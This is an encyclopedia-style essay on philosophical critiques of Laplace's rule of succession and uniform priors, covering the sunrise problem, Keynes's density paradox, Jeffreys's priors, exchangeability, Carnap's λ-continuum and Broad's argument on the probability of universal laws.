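# Classical philosophical critiques of Laplace's rule of succession and uniform priors

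## Laplace's rule of succession and the sunrise

Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for judging how likely an event is to happen again, given how often it has happened so far. Each occasion on which the event could happen, such as a day, a coin toss or a draw from an urn, is called a trial, and each occurrence is called a success. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 4/5 after three successes in three trials and 1/5 after three failures.

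Pierre-Simon Laplace published his general method for reasoning from observed events to their causes in 1774. The best-known statement of the rule of succession is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of a book first published in 1814. There he applied the rule to the rising of the sun. According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, this passage perhaps earned him more ridicule than any other. David Hume had posed the problem of induction, which is the question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The sunrise example mattered because the rule was the classical attempt to answer Hume with arithmetic in the simplest cases.

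### Deriving the rule

Laplace led up to the rule with an urn that holds two balls, each of them white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. This result has a probability of 1/4 if the urn holds one ball of each colour, and is certain if both balls are white. Laplace took these two possibilities to be equally probable before the draws, so their prior probabilities are equal. Their posterior probabilities, those after the draws, are in the ratio of 1/4 to 1, so they are 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white urn. The mixed urn yields white on the next draw half the time and the all-white urn always does, so the probability of a third white is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

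The rule of succession follows from the same steps once a continuous range of possibilities replaces the two urns. Suppose that the event has a constant but unknown success rate p, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the trials are independent, so that once p is fixed the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. Suppose also that every value of p is equally probable beforehand, which is to adopt a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and n − s failures is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Weighting each p by that quantity and averaging gives the probability of success on the next trial:

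∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When every trial so far has succeeded, a reader can check this by hand. The integral of pⁿ is 1/(n + 1) and that of pⁿ⁺¹ is 1/(n + 2), and dividing the second by the first leaves (n + 1)/(n + 2). Asking for m further successes in a row, instead of one, puts pⁿ⁺ᵐ in the numerator, and the answer becomes (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). In the opposite case, with n failures and no success, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2).

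Laplace's rule is easier to remember as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the ordinary frequency. More generally, a beta prior, with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, acts like *a* imaginary (or "virtual") successes and *b* imaginary failures, where *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. The probability of success is a/(a + b) on the first trial and (s + a)/(n + a + b) after s successes in n trials. The uniform prior is the beta distribution with a = b = 1. After n straight successes it becomes the beta distribution with a = n + 1 and b = 1, and *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) presents Laplace's result in this form.

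The case for the uniform prior starts with Laplace's definition of probability as the share of favourable cases among equally possible ones, meaning cases about whose existence we are equally undecided. Later writers call the underlying idea the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if no known reason favours one over another. Applied to an unknown success rate, the principle makes a rate between 0.2 and 0.3 as probable as one between 0.8 and 0.9. Laplace admitted that judging which cases are equally possible is among the most delicate points of the theory, and John Maynard Keynes later used the example of a substance of unknown density to press this difficulty.

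### The bet on tomorrow

Laplace placed the beginning of history five thousand years back, or 1,826,213 days, and assumed that the sun had risen on each of them. The rule then gives a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215 that it will rise tomorrow, which he stated as a bet of 1,826,214 to one. Under the same assumptions, the formula for a run of m further successes gives exactly one half when m is 1,826,214. Anyone who accepts Laplace's odds for tomorrow must therefore also accept that there is only an even chance of the sun rising every day for the next five thousand years.

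The sunrise example is older than Laplace's rule. Hume wrote in 1739 that a person would appear ridiculous who called tomorrow's sunrise only probable, even though only experience assures us of it. Richard Price took up the question in 1764, in an appendix to his friend Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay on inferring an unknown chance from observed results. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that Price's deeper motive was to refute Hume on miracles. Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set and does not know whether it will come back. After one return this observer could hold odds of 3 to 1, and after a million returns odds of 2 to the millionth power to 1.

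Those odds are much higher than Laplace's because Price was answering a different question. As Zabell explains, Price calculated the probability that the sun's chance of returning is better than even, and even a modest record of sunrises makes that nearly certain. Tomorrow's sunrise is less certain, since a chance of 0.99 is far better than even but would still leave several dark days a year. The naturalist Buffon had used a similar power of 2 for the odds of tomorrow's sunrise, and Laplace corrected him.

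Laplace's odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow rest on three assumptions. The first is that sunrises have a constant rate and are independent given that rate. Laplace himself wrote that if someone swaps the coin before every toss, past tosses can give no information about the next. The second is that all rates are equally probable, which implies that before the first dawn the sun was as likely as not to appear. The third is that the observer knows nothing else that bears on the matter.

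Nobody who knows any astronomy is in that last position. Laplace wrote in his next sentence that the odds are "incomparably greater" for a person who recognizes what regulates days and seasons and sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". Critics have often quoted the bet without this qualification. Price had likewise warned that his deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature", and the statistician Adolphe Quetelet did a similar calculation about the tides for someone who had never seen them. The English logician Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief advocate in Britain, called the rule's probabilities "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge".

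On this defence, Laplace did not believe that the sun had a one-in-1.8-million chance of not rising the next morning. But De Morgan's word "minima" is too strong, because further knowledge can also lower the probability that the rule gives. The philosopher of science John Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, compares sunrises with people waking up. A man of twenty has woken on about 7,300 mornings, so the rule gives him roughly a 1 in 7,300 chance of not waking tomorrow, whereas the American mortality tables that Norton uses imply about 1 in 311,000. In this case knowledge raises the probability of waking, as De Morgan expected. But a woman of a hundred has woken some 36,500 times, so the rule puts her risk at about 1 in 36,500, a fifth of the young man's, while the tables put it at about 1 in 1,000. Under the rule, each morning she wakes lowers her estimated risk,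 even though her actual risk is rising at that age.

### Norton's objection

Norton raises a more basic objection, which Laplace's caveat does not answer. On his "material" theory of induction, no formal rule works everywhere; an inference from observed to unobserved cases is sound only where facts about the particular subject support it. He grants that the rule of succession is a correct theorem and describes a case in which it is also the right way to reason. An urn contains many coins, with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and it always lands heads. The uniform prior fits this case because it matches the actual distribution of biases in the urn.

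Sunrises do not come from such an urn. The Earth's rotation links each one to the next, and an event violent enough to stop one would presumably stop those that followed, so independence fails badly. A defender can reply that the calculation was meant only for an observer who does not know this. Norton answers that such an observer should not use the calculation at all. If we know only that there has been a string of successes, and not what they are successes of, we cannot say anything about the next one. Ignorance does not justify the uniform prior, which is a strong opinion. Someone who adopts it is 99 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that the success rate lies below 0.99.

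The beta priors show how much the sunrise figure depends on this opinion. After n successes and no failures, the odds on another success are n + a to b. With millions of days on record, it hardly matters whether a is 1 or 10, but the odds vary inversely with b, the number of imaginary failures, which the observed sunrises do not help to determine. If b is one tenth instead of 1, Laplace's 1.8 million to one becomes 18 million to one; if b is 10, the odds drop to about 180,000 to one.

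One could represent ignorance by a set of priors instead of a single one. Norton also considers this approach and argues that it fails. If the set contains every possible prior, then however long the record of sunrises, some priors in it will lead to any chosen probability for tomorrow's, and the observer learns nothing. He is right about the full set, but the objection is weaker if one excludes a few extreme priors, since every value of b between 0.1 and 10 still makes tomorrow's sunrise very probable. Excluding them is itself a judgement, however, and on Norton's view it needs facts to support it. Someone prepared to make that judgement can still be roughly confident that the sun will rise, but without Laplace's precision.

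### From the urn of nature to exchangeability

Applying the rule to the sunrise assumes that days resemble draws from an urn, and for a long time the rule's supporters asserted this without arguing for it. Condorcet, Laplace's older mentor, held in 1785 that our reason for expecting the sun tomorrow is of the same kind as our reason for expecting a white ball from an urn with ten million white balls and one black one. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier objected in 1799 that a child or an animal expects the sunrise without calculating anything. Joseph Bertrand later added that the probability of a sunrise varies from one mind to another, whereas the urn problem has one correct answer. In the 1870s the logician William Stanley Jevons still compared nature to an infinite ballot box from which balls emerge one after another. Zabell, who collects these exchanges, finds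 surprisingly little argument in them.

In 1924 the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson found a way to do without the urn. He assumed that if we know how many results of each kind a series contains, every order in which they might have come is equally probable. Success, success, failure is then as probable as failure, success, success. Trials to which someone assigns probabilities in this way are now called exchangeable, and observing nature resembles drawing from an urn to the extent that the observer judges the observations exchangeable. To recover Laplace's rule, Johnson still had to assume that all proportions of successes are equally probable. He later replaced this assumption with a weaker postulate for three or more kinds of result, under which the probability of a given kind depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of trials. If there are t kinds, and one has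 occurred s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is (s + k)/(n + kt). Here k may be any positive number, and the postulate does not single out Laplace's choice, k = 1.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities are degrees of a person's belief, went further in 1931. He proved that if someone regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes is irrelevant to their probability, then that person's probabilities are the same as if the trials were tosses of one coin of unknown bias p, with some prior over p. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The probability of any particular sequence with s successes in n trials is the average of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ under that prior. De Finetti therefore doesn't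 need Laplace's assumption that the sun has a fixed but unknown physical chance of rising, because the "unknown rate" follows from the observer's own judgement of exchangeability.

The theorem also yields a qualitative account of induction. As the record grows, people with very different priors who all judge the trials exchangeable will come to expect future successes at close to the observed frequency. Zabell calls this a coherence explanation, because consistency requires anyone who treats past and future alike in this way to learn from the past. But a person certain that a coin is fair has put a point mass (a positive probability on one exact value) at one half and no probability anywhere else, so no run of heads will change their expectation. In a finite series of exchangeable trials, a success can even make the next one less likely. For example, each white ball drawn without replacement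 from an urn known to hold five white balls and five black makes the next ball less likely to be white.

Exchangeability does not restore Laplace's number either. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) gives a general rule of succession for any exchangeable trials. After n successes and no failures, the odds on another success are Laplace's odds, n + 1 to 1, multiplied by the ratio of the prior probability of a perfect record over all n + 1 trials to that of a record with exactly one failure. In Laplace's rule, this ratio is 1. Someone who thought from the start that a sun that never fails was a thousand times more probable than one that fails on exactly one day in five thousand years should offer odds a thousand times longer than Laplace's on the same evidence, and would be just as consistent.

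The judgement of exchangeability is also open to doubt. Wolfgang Schwarz does not think that rational degrees of belief about such sequences should be exchangeable, and he notes that Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey fall back on weaker symmetry conditions here. In the sunrise case, exchangeability makes a thousand sunrises followed by a thousand dark mornings as probable as any particular sequence that scatters the same dark mornings among the sunrises. Anyone who suspects that the sun would never rise again after failing to rise once must reject this, and de Finetti's theorem does not show that they are wrong.

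## Keynes's substance of unknown density and the choice of equally likely cases

To apply the principle of indifference, on which Laplace's uniform prior rests, one must first divide the possibilities into cases. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name and argued that different divisions lead to contradictory probabilities. He collected examples of these contradictions, many of them from the German physiologist Johannes von Kries. In one example, if we know nothing about the populations of countries, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we treat the British Isles as a single case, the same principle makes him equally likely to live in either.

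A continuous quantity has no smallest units, so we cannot resolve the example of a substance of unknown density by counting them, as one might for the British Isles by treating them as two cases. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance (the space a given mass takes up, compared with water) lies between 1 and 3. By the principle of indifference, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. The specific density is 1 divided by the specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to lie between 1/3 and 2/3 as between 2/3 and 1. But a density between 2/3 and 1 corresponds to a volume between 1 and 1.5, so the volume is now as likely to lie between 1 and 1.5 as between 1.5 and 3.

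The two answers contradict each other. If volumes from 1 to 2 have probability 1/2, and volumes from 1 to 1.5 also have probability 1/2, then volumes from 1.5 to 2 must have probability 0. But indifference about volume gives that range a probability of 1/4. We cannot resolve the contradiction by asking which quantity is the real one, since volume and density are two ways of measuring the same property.

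A success rate raises the same problem. We can describe a coin by p, its chance of landing heads, or by p², its chance of landing heads twice running. A uniform prior over p² is a beta prior over p with a = 2 and b = 1. Under this prior, the probability of heads is 2/3 on the first toss instead of 1/2, and (n + 2)/(n + 3) after n straight heads instead of Laplace's (n + 1)/(n + 2). Most people would find p the more natural description, but the principle of indifference has no rule for choosing the more natural one.

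### Keynes's repair

To save the principle, Keynes added two conditions. First, the relevant evidence must be symmetrical between the alternatives, which we can judge only by deciding, case by case, which facts are relevant. Second, neither alternative may be one that we know how to split into two possible, mutually exclusive alternatives "of the same form". "He lives in the British Isles" splits into two statements of the form "he lives in such-and-such a place", so the principle does not apply to it. Nor does it apply to a range of volumes, since any range splits into two smaller ranges. The contradiction therefore disappears, because neither answer is legitimate.

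As a result, the question about the substance has no numerical answer. Keynes accepted this, since he held that most probabilities are not numbers. In a review of the *Treatise*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) explained that, on Keynes's account, we can measure a probability only where the possibilities divide into exclusive and equally probable alternatives, which happens in games of chance and in few other cases.

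Keynes's repair seems doubtful even on its own terms. For a point on a line, he allowed us to cut the line into segments of a fixed length and ask which segment contains the point. "The point is in the third segment" does not split into other statements of that form, so the principle of indifference applies. But the same is true for the substance of "the volume is in the first of the two intervals of length 1" and "the density is in the first of the two intervals of length 1/3". The principle therefore applies to both descriptions, and they give conflicting probabilities as before. Keynes excluded this move on the ground that we have no definite units for calling two ranges of volume equal. That may be right, but then the condition about form is not enough to establish his verdict, which also depends on a judgement about units.

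Frank Ramsey, then a second-year undergraduate, reviewed the book in January 1922 and doubted the logical relations on which Keynes's judgements of relevance depend. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, describes the review as a first version of Ramsey's later, fuller critique. Ramsey could find no probability relation between "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". He also argued that a probability might well be a number that we fail to find because our logical insight is imperfect. If so, the failure of the principle of indifference in the density case would not show that the probability has no numerical value. Keynes had warned that if probabilities can lie beyond our insight, we can never know what degree of belief the evidence justifies.

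### Keynes on the rule of succession

In chapter XXX, Keynes criticized Laplace's rule itself. He thought the idea of an "unknown probability" was incoherent, because if our evidence does not settle the probability of success, it does not settle the probability that this probability is 0.3 either, and so on without end. He also argued that the derivation contradicts itself. It starts from the assumption that the probability is unknown but concludes that, before any trial, it is 1/2. It also gives n successes in a row the probability pⁿ, as if they were independent, although its result implies that each success makes the next more likely.

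These are the weaker objections. In his review *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, the statistician Robert (2010) finds that Keynes repeatedly confuses the chance p with an observer's estimate of it. The trials are independent only for someone who knows p. Averaging p² over the uniform prior confirms this, since it gives 1/3 for two successes, the same as multiplying 1/2 for the first by 2/3 for the second. De Finetti's theorem later made it unnecessary to refer to an unknown chance.

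Keynes's complaint about the numbers is harder to answer. If an event, however complex, has had only one chance to happen and did not, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/3 next time. We can easily think of four such events that exclude one another, and their probabilities would add up to more than 1. The usual remedy is to count all the kinds of result, as Johnson's formula does. With five kinds, and the formula's constant set to Laplace's value of 1, the four that did not occur on the first trial each get 1/6. This restores consistency, but the answer now depends on how many kinds we distinguish, as in the British Isles problem.

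Keynes also attacked Karl Pearson's attempt to support the uniform prior with experience. Pearson, a statistician, had argued in 1907 that the ratios we meet in practice do not cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that they cluster heavily near 0 and 1. Nobody thinks that the share of a population with red hair, or with the surname Jones, is as likely to be above a half as below it. Nor could all ratios be uniformly distributed, because if two unconnected traits each have a frequency drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the frequency with which they occur together is below one half about 85 per cent of the time.

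Pearson had used the uniform prior to infer that if 10 of 100 people sampled have a disease, the percentage in a second hundred is as likely as not to fall between 7.85 and 13.71. His inference used no information about how the people were sampled, and Keynes called it "so foolish a theorem that to entertain it is discreditable". But the argument from red hair counts only against the uniform prior. Someone who learns that such frequencies are usually low can choose a beta prior that reflects this and still reason in Laplace's way.

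### Jeffreys's priors

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, thought that the fault lay in the uniform prior and looked for priors that would give the same answer on either scale. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, go through his proposals. For a quantity v that must be positive, Jeffreys made the prior proportional to 1/v, which gives equal probability to equal ratios: the range from 1 to 2 gets as much as the range from 2 to 4. In Keynes's example, the probability that the volume lies between 1 and 2 is then

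(ln 2 − ln 1) ÷ (ln 3 − ln 1) = ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

Volumes from 1 to 2 correspond to densities from 1/2 to 1. A prior proportional to 1/density gives this range a probability of (ln 1 − ln ½) ÷ (ln 1 − ln ⅓), which is again ln 2/ln 3. Uniform priors over volume and over density give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, respectively.

The agreement extends to any power of v. This matters in physics because, as Jeffreys noted, some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square. But the agreement does not extend to every change of scale. If we describe the substance by v + 1 and make the prior proportional to 1/(v + 1), the probability that v lies between 1 and 2 is 0.58. Robert and colleagues partly defend Jeffreys on the grounds that powers of a quantity have meaningful units and most other transformations do not. Another difficulty is that when the range has no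 limits, as in Keynes's example without the bounds of 1 and 3, the prior has an infinite total and so is not a probability distribution.

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, gave a more general rule, which makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change when the unknown quantity changes slightly. Choosing a new scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others, and the prior given by the rule changes by exactly the amount needed to compensate. For a success rate p, the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the beta distribution with a = b = 1/2. We get the same forecasts whether we apply the rule to p or to p².

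With this prior, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + ½)/(n + 1). After one failure that is 1/4, a little lower than the 1/3 that Keynes found absurd. But before any trial the probability of success is still one half, because the prior treats success and failure alike. Jeffreys solved the problem of how to measure the rate, but left open why "red" and "not red" should start out equally probable and what should count as one trial. He does not seem to have thought the prior much of an improvement for success rates, since he remarked that "we may as well use the uniform distribution".

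*Des specificites de l'approche bayesienne et de ses justifications en statistique inferentielle* (2014) points out another drawback of the general rule, which is that the prior depends on the plan of the experiment. Suppose a run of ten trials has nine failures and then a success. If the experimenter planned to make ten trials, the prior above gives a probability of 0.136 for the next success. If the plan was to continue until the first success, Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior, proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the same ten results lead to a probability of 0.095.

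### The urn and Carnap's continuum

The choice of cases affects induction most in an example that George Boole gave in 1854 and Keynes took up. An urn holds four balls, each black or white. We could treat each possible number of black balls, from zero to four, as equally probable, so that each has probability 1/5. Or we could treat each of the sixteen ways of colouring the individual balls as equally probable. Two black balls can then arise in six ways and four in only one, so their probabilities are 6/16 and 1/16.

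Under the second choice, we cannot learn from experience. If every colouring is equally probable, each ball is black or white with probability one half whatever colours the others have, so seeing three black balls does not change the probability that the fourth is black. Likewise, if every sequence of successes and failures in a series of trials is equally probable, the probability of success on the next trial is still one half after a million successes. Laplace's rule follows from the first choice, which makes every proportion equally probable.

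Keynes's amended principle favours the second choice, which treats the colourings as equally likely. An urn can be half black in more ways than it can be quarter black, and he held that this difference is relevant evidence, so the proportions can't be treated as equally likely. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had also accepted only equally likely colourings. The form of the principle that Keynes thought sound therefore gives no support to learning from experience, and he based induction on the analogy between instances instead.

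Neither choice is obviously right in general. In von Kries's version, two cards from different packs lie face down, and the one we turn over is black. The probability that the other card is black is 1/2 if the four ordered pairs of colours are equally likely, but 2/3 if the equally likely cases are both black, both red and one of each. Here 1/2 is plainly better, but that is because we know how packs of cards are made up. If someone had filled an urn from a single bag of unknown contents, the colour of the first ball drawn would be evidence about the colour of the second.

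The logician Rudolf Carnap, who like Keynes took probability to be a logical relation, hesitated between these options. In 1952 he set out a whole range of rules between them. Let k be the number of kinds of result, n the number of trials so far and n_i the number of results of kind i. The probability that the next result is of kind i is then

(n_i + λ/k)/(n + λ),

where λ is zero or any positive number. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, n_i/n, and the initial probability, 1/k, and λ is the number of observations that the initial probability is worth. With two kinds, it corresponds to a beta prior with λ/2 virtual successes and λ/2 virtual failures.

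This is the formula that Johnson had drawn from his postulate about twenty years earlier, with λ/k as the constant added to each count. The probabilities of all the kinds must add up to 1. If one past result had been of kind B instead of kind A, the other kinds would keep their probabilities, because their own counts and the total would not change, so B's probability must rise by as much as A's falls. When there are at least three kinds, the counts of A and B can take many values for the same total, and this is possible only if every additional occurrence raises a kind's probability by the same amount. The requirement that the order of results make no difference then determines how that amount shrinks as trials accumulate, except for one constant, which is Carnap's λ. With two kinds, the count of one fixes the count of the other, so the argument fails and we have to assume that the increases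 are equal.

Here are the probabilities of another success, with two kinds of result, after ten successes in ten trials and after a hundred in a hundred:

| λ | Corresponding rule | After 10 of 10 | After 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observed frequency alone | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Jeffreys's prior for a success rate | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 2 | Laplace's rule | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 20 | Strong expectation of rates near one half | 0.667 | 0.917 |
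| Infinity | Every sequence equally probable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For any finite λ, enough data will outweigh the initial probability. Robert observes that modern statisticians worry less than Keynes did about indifference, because they treat a prior as a reference tool for handling data, not as an expression of the truth. That attitude is reasonable after a hundred trials, but after ten, the probability of a failure on the next trial is 0.045 under one choice of λ and 0.333 under another.

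A small λ suits a world in which things of a kind mostly behave alike. Jeffreys's value of 1 gives a probability of about 0.41 to success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 0.2 under the uniform prior. A large λ suits a world in which most rates are near one half, and with λ = 20 more than nine tenths of the prior lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone testing the melting point of a pure chemical has reason to choose a value close to zero, and someone tossing ordinary coins should choose a very large one. Both choices rely on facts we have learned from other chemicals and coins. This is a good way to choose λ in practice, but it depends on earlier inductions and so cannot explain why induction is reasonable. Consistency alone cannot justify a choice of λ either, because every row of the table with a positive λ, including the last, is consistent.

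### Indifference and inductive scepticism

Michael Huemer argued in 2009 that we can choose the cases in a principled way, by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities that explain the others. Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* gives one of Huemer's examples. Someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag and switches a lamp on if it is red and off otherwise. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives red a probability of 1/2, while treating the three colors as equally likely gives 1/3. The second answer seems right because the marble's color explains the state of the lamp. For a repeated process, Huemer holds that the objective chance of success explains the sequence of results, so we should spread probability evenly over values of the chance rather than over sequences. This gives Laplace's uniform prior.

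The argument assumes that the chance stays the same from one trial to the next, and a sceptic about induction has no reason to grant that. Huemer answers that we need only give a stable chance some positive probability, however small. Suppose we give it 1 per cent and otherwise treat the trials as tosses of a fair coin. Ten successes in a row are far more probable with a stable chance of unknown size than with a fair coin, so they raise the probability of a stable chance to nearly a half. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then about 0.70. After twenty successes in a row, it is about 0.95.

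Smithson objects that this unfairly attributes to the sceptic a hypothesis on which the record would be an astonishing coincidence. A sceptic can instead propose that the chance has been stable until now and will be zero from the next trial on. This hypothesis fits past successes as well as Huemer's does, so no record of them can favour one over the other. If the two start out equally probable, the probability of another success tends towards one half, not 1, as the record grows.

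Huemer's defenders might reply that these hypotheses are not comparable. On their behalf, Smithson suggests a fairer procedure of being indifferent between the most specific hypotheses available, each of which fully describes how the chance varies over time. Constant chances are then a negligible fraction of the possibilities. Whatever the chance has been so far, it is below one half at the next trial in as many possible continuations as it is above, so indifference supports the sceptic. Like Keynes's ban on divisible alternatives, the procedure favours the most specific cases, and it gives the same result as treating all colourings of the urn as equally probable.

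This goes too far as a positive argument for scepticism. An infinite collection of possible histories has no single obvious uniform distribution, and the one that yields Smithson's result assumes the sceptic's view of the world from the start, by treating the chance at each moment as unrelated to the chance at every other. But the defender of induction has the same problem, because indifference does not justify a preference for constant chances either.

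Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, defends logical probability without claiming that there is always one correct prior. He thinks logical considerations need only make some priors better than others, much as disagreement in ethics does not show that all moral views are equally good. Uniform priors over a quantity and over its square may both be reasonable even if a uniform prior over its hundredth power is not. In Keynes's example, the probability that the volume is between 1 and 2 is 0.5 under a uniform prior over volume, 0.75 under a uniform prior over density, and 0.63 under Jeffreys's prior. No one would propose a uniform prior over the hundredth power of the volume, which makes that probability less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

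Franklin also defends the use of symmetry where data are scarcest, which is where critics have found Laplace's rule most ridiculous. The Talmud discusses whether a woman should have a third son circumcised after two have died from it. There is no long series of cases to consult, and a parent who may choose any prior can justify either decision, yet the rabbis were surely right that two or three deaths are substantial evidence. This makes a strong case for some rule under which a few trials change the probability substantially, though not for Laplace's in particular. Franklin can also answer Smithson's rival hypothesis, on which the chance drops to zero just after the latest observation. He counts simplicity among the logical grounds for preferring one hypothesis to another, and a constant chance is simpler than one that changes at exactly that moment. But then the preference for simple hypotheses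 supports the induction, and indifference only divides the probability among the hypotheses that this preference leaves open.

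## Broad's urn and the near-zero probability of general laws

For a run of successes, the hypothesis that the event always happens is simpler than the hypothesis that it has a constant chance. Many scientific laws are universal generalizations, which are claims about every member of a class, such as "all ravens are black". After a long run of black ravens, Laplace's rule makes the next one almost certain to be black. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, showed that the same assumptions give almost no probability to the law that all ravens are black.

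Broad imagined drawing counters from a bag, and Zabell restates the problem with an urn. The urn holds N balls, each black or white, and every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally probable beforehand. Someone draws m balls at random without putting any back, and all of them are black. The next ball is then black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2). This is Laplace's figure, and it does not depend on N.

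Isaac Todhunter, a Victorian historian of probability, called this coincidence remarkable. Zabell explains it by exchangeability. With both Laplace's coin of unknown bias and Broad's urn, every order of the same results is equally probable, and so is every number of successes in N trials. Those two facts fix the probability of every sequence, so drawing all N balls from the urn is equivalent to tossing Laplace's coin N times.

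The probability of the law follows quickly. Applying the rule of succession at each draw, the probability that the first m balls are all black is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1),

because everything else cancels. In the same way, the probability that all N balls are black is 1/(N + 1). If all N are black, the first m certainly are, so we get the posterior probability of the law by dividing the second figure by the first:

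1/(N + 1) ÷ 1/(m + 1) = (m + 1)/(N + 1).

(Zabell misprints the denominator as N + 2 in one passage, though he derives it correctly elsewhere.)

Suppose the urn holds a million balls and we have drawn a thousand, all black. The next ball is black with probability 0.999, but the probability that all the balls are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. We would have to draw half the balls to raise that probability to one half. For any fixed number of draws, it tends to zero as the number of balls in the urn grows. The same problem affects the law that all ravens are black, because the ravens anyone has examined are a tiny share of all the ravens there have been and will be.

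Others had found all of this before Broad. Prevost and L'Huilier derived the rule for the next ball from a finite urn in 1799, and Bishop Charles Terrot of Edinburgh derived it again in 1853. De Morgan pointed out in 1838 that finite experience gives no probability to an unlimited law, and the German philosopher J. J. Fries objected to the whole approach in 1842 because it gave laws a low probability. But it was Broad's paper that prompted Jeffreys to look for a remedy.

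### From counters to crows

Broad thought that laws of nature had even weaker support than the urn suggests. His example was the law that all crows are black. An observer may count the same crow twice, and crows might change colour. Above all, nobody can take a fair sample of crows, because future crows and most distant ones are out of reach. Europeans who had seen only white swans, for example, were wrong to think that all swans were white, because Australia has black ones.

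He also calculated how much an unfair sample matters. If only v of the N crows are within reach, and the sample is fair only among those, he put the probability of the law at no more than

(m + 1)/[(v + 1)(N − v + 1)].

If a thousand crows out of a million have been observed, all of them black, and half of the million are within reach, the probability that every crow is black is about four in a billion. The calculation assumes that crows within reach are no evidence about the others. That is a definite opinion, though Broad presented it as a mere lack of information. Someone who judges all the crows exchangeable, whether within reach or not, still gets a probability of (m + 1)/(N + 1).

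Broad saw a further problem with predicting events. The next counter drawn from the bag could have come out earlier, but nobody could have observed tomorrow's sunrise before today. Broad therefore denied that Laplace's rule supports even a prediction of the next sunrise. Predictions about crows fail too, because they assume that crows will keep their colour, which is a claim about later events. He concluded that induction needs some premise about nature in addition to the laws of probability. In *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) looked for this premise, without which induction would be "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

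De Finetti's theorem is a partial answer to Broad, since anyone who judges past and future sunrises exchangeable can use the past ones to predict the future ones. Broad could fairly reply that this judgement is the extra premise he was asking for.

### Why laws start out so improbable

Drawing a thousand black balls supports the law substantially, multiplying its probability by 1,001. The result is still small because the law started at one in 1,000,001. Broad himself noticed why it started so low. The calculation treats all the possible proportions as equally probable, and only two of them, none and all, are laws.

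The uniform prior is therefore biased against laws, with odds of N to 1 against the hypothesis that every ball is black. Zabell calls this the "hidden baggage" of an assumption that looks like mere symmetry. When the series of trials is infinite, the law requires the success rate p to be exactly 1. The uniform prior gives any single point in a continuous range zero probability, and no number of successes can raise it.

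Claims that fall slightly short of a general law are much more probable. If the first thousand balls drawn from the urn of a million are all black, the probability that at least 99 per cent of the million are black is 99.996 per cent, and the probability that at least 99.9 per cent are black is about 63 per cent. The probability that all of them are black is only 0.1 per cent.

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and her collaborator Jeffreys gave this as part of their answer. In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), they proved that a large sample makes it probable that the whole class has nearly the same composition, even if the class is far larger than the sample, unless the prior is very peculiar. We may therefore infer that non-black crows are a small fraction of all crows, which they thought was all that anyone infers in practice, given that albinos exist. But they conceded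 Broad's point about laws that allow no exceptions, for which experience alone is not enough and "some further datum is required".

### De Morgan's acceptance

One can also accept the result and deny that it is a defect. De Morgan held that experience supports only "a definite and limited continuance" of even the most stable things. He calculated that if we have examined 100 instances and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing with the first hundred. Price and Laplace had taken a similar view.

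Keynes made fun of this position. A German professor named Bobek had used Laplace's record of sunrises to calculate that the probability of the sun rising every day for the next 4,000 years was about two thirds. Keynes called this "a result less dear to our natural prejudices" than Laplace's bet on tomorrow. Bobek's figure is too high, and Zabell recalculates it as 1,826,214/3,287,184, or 0.56.

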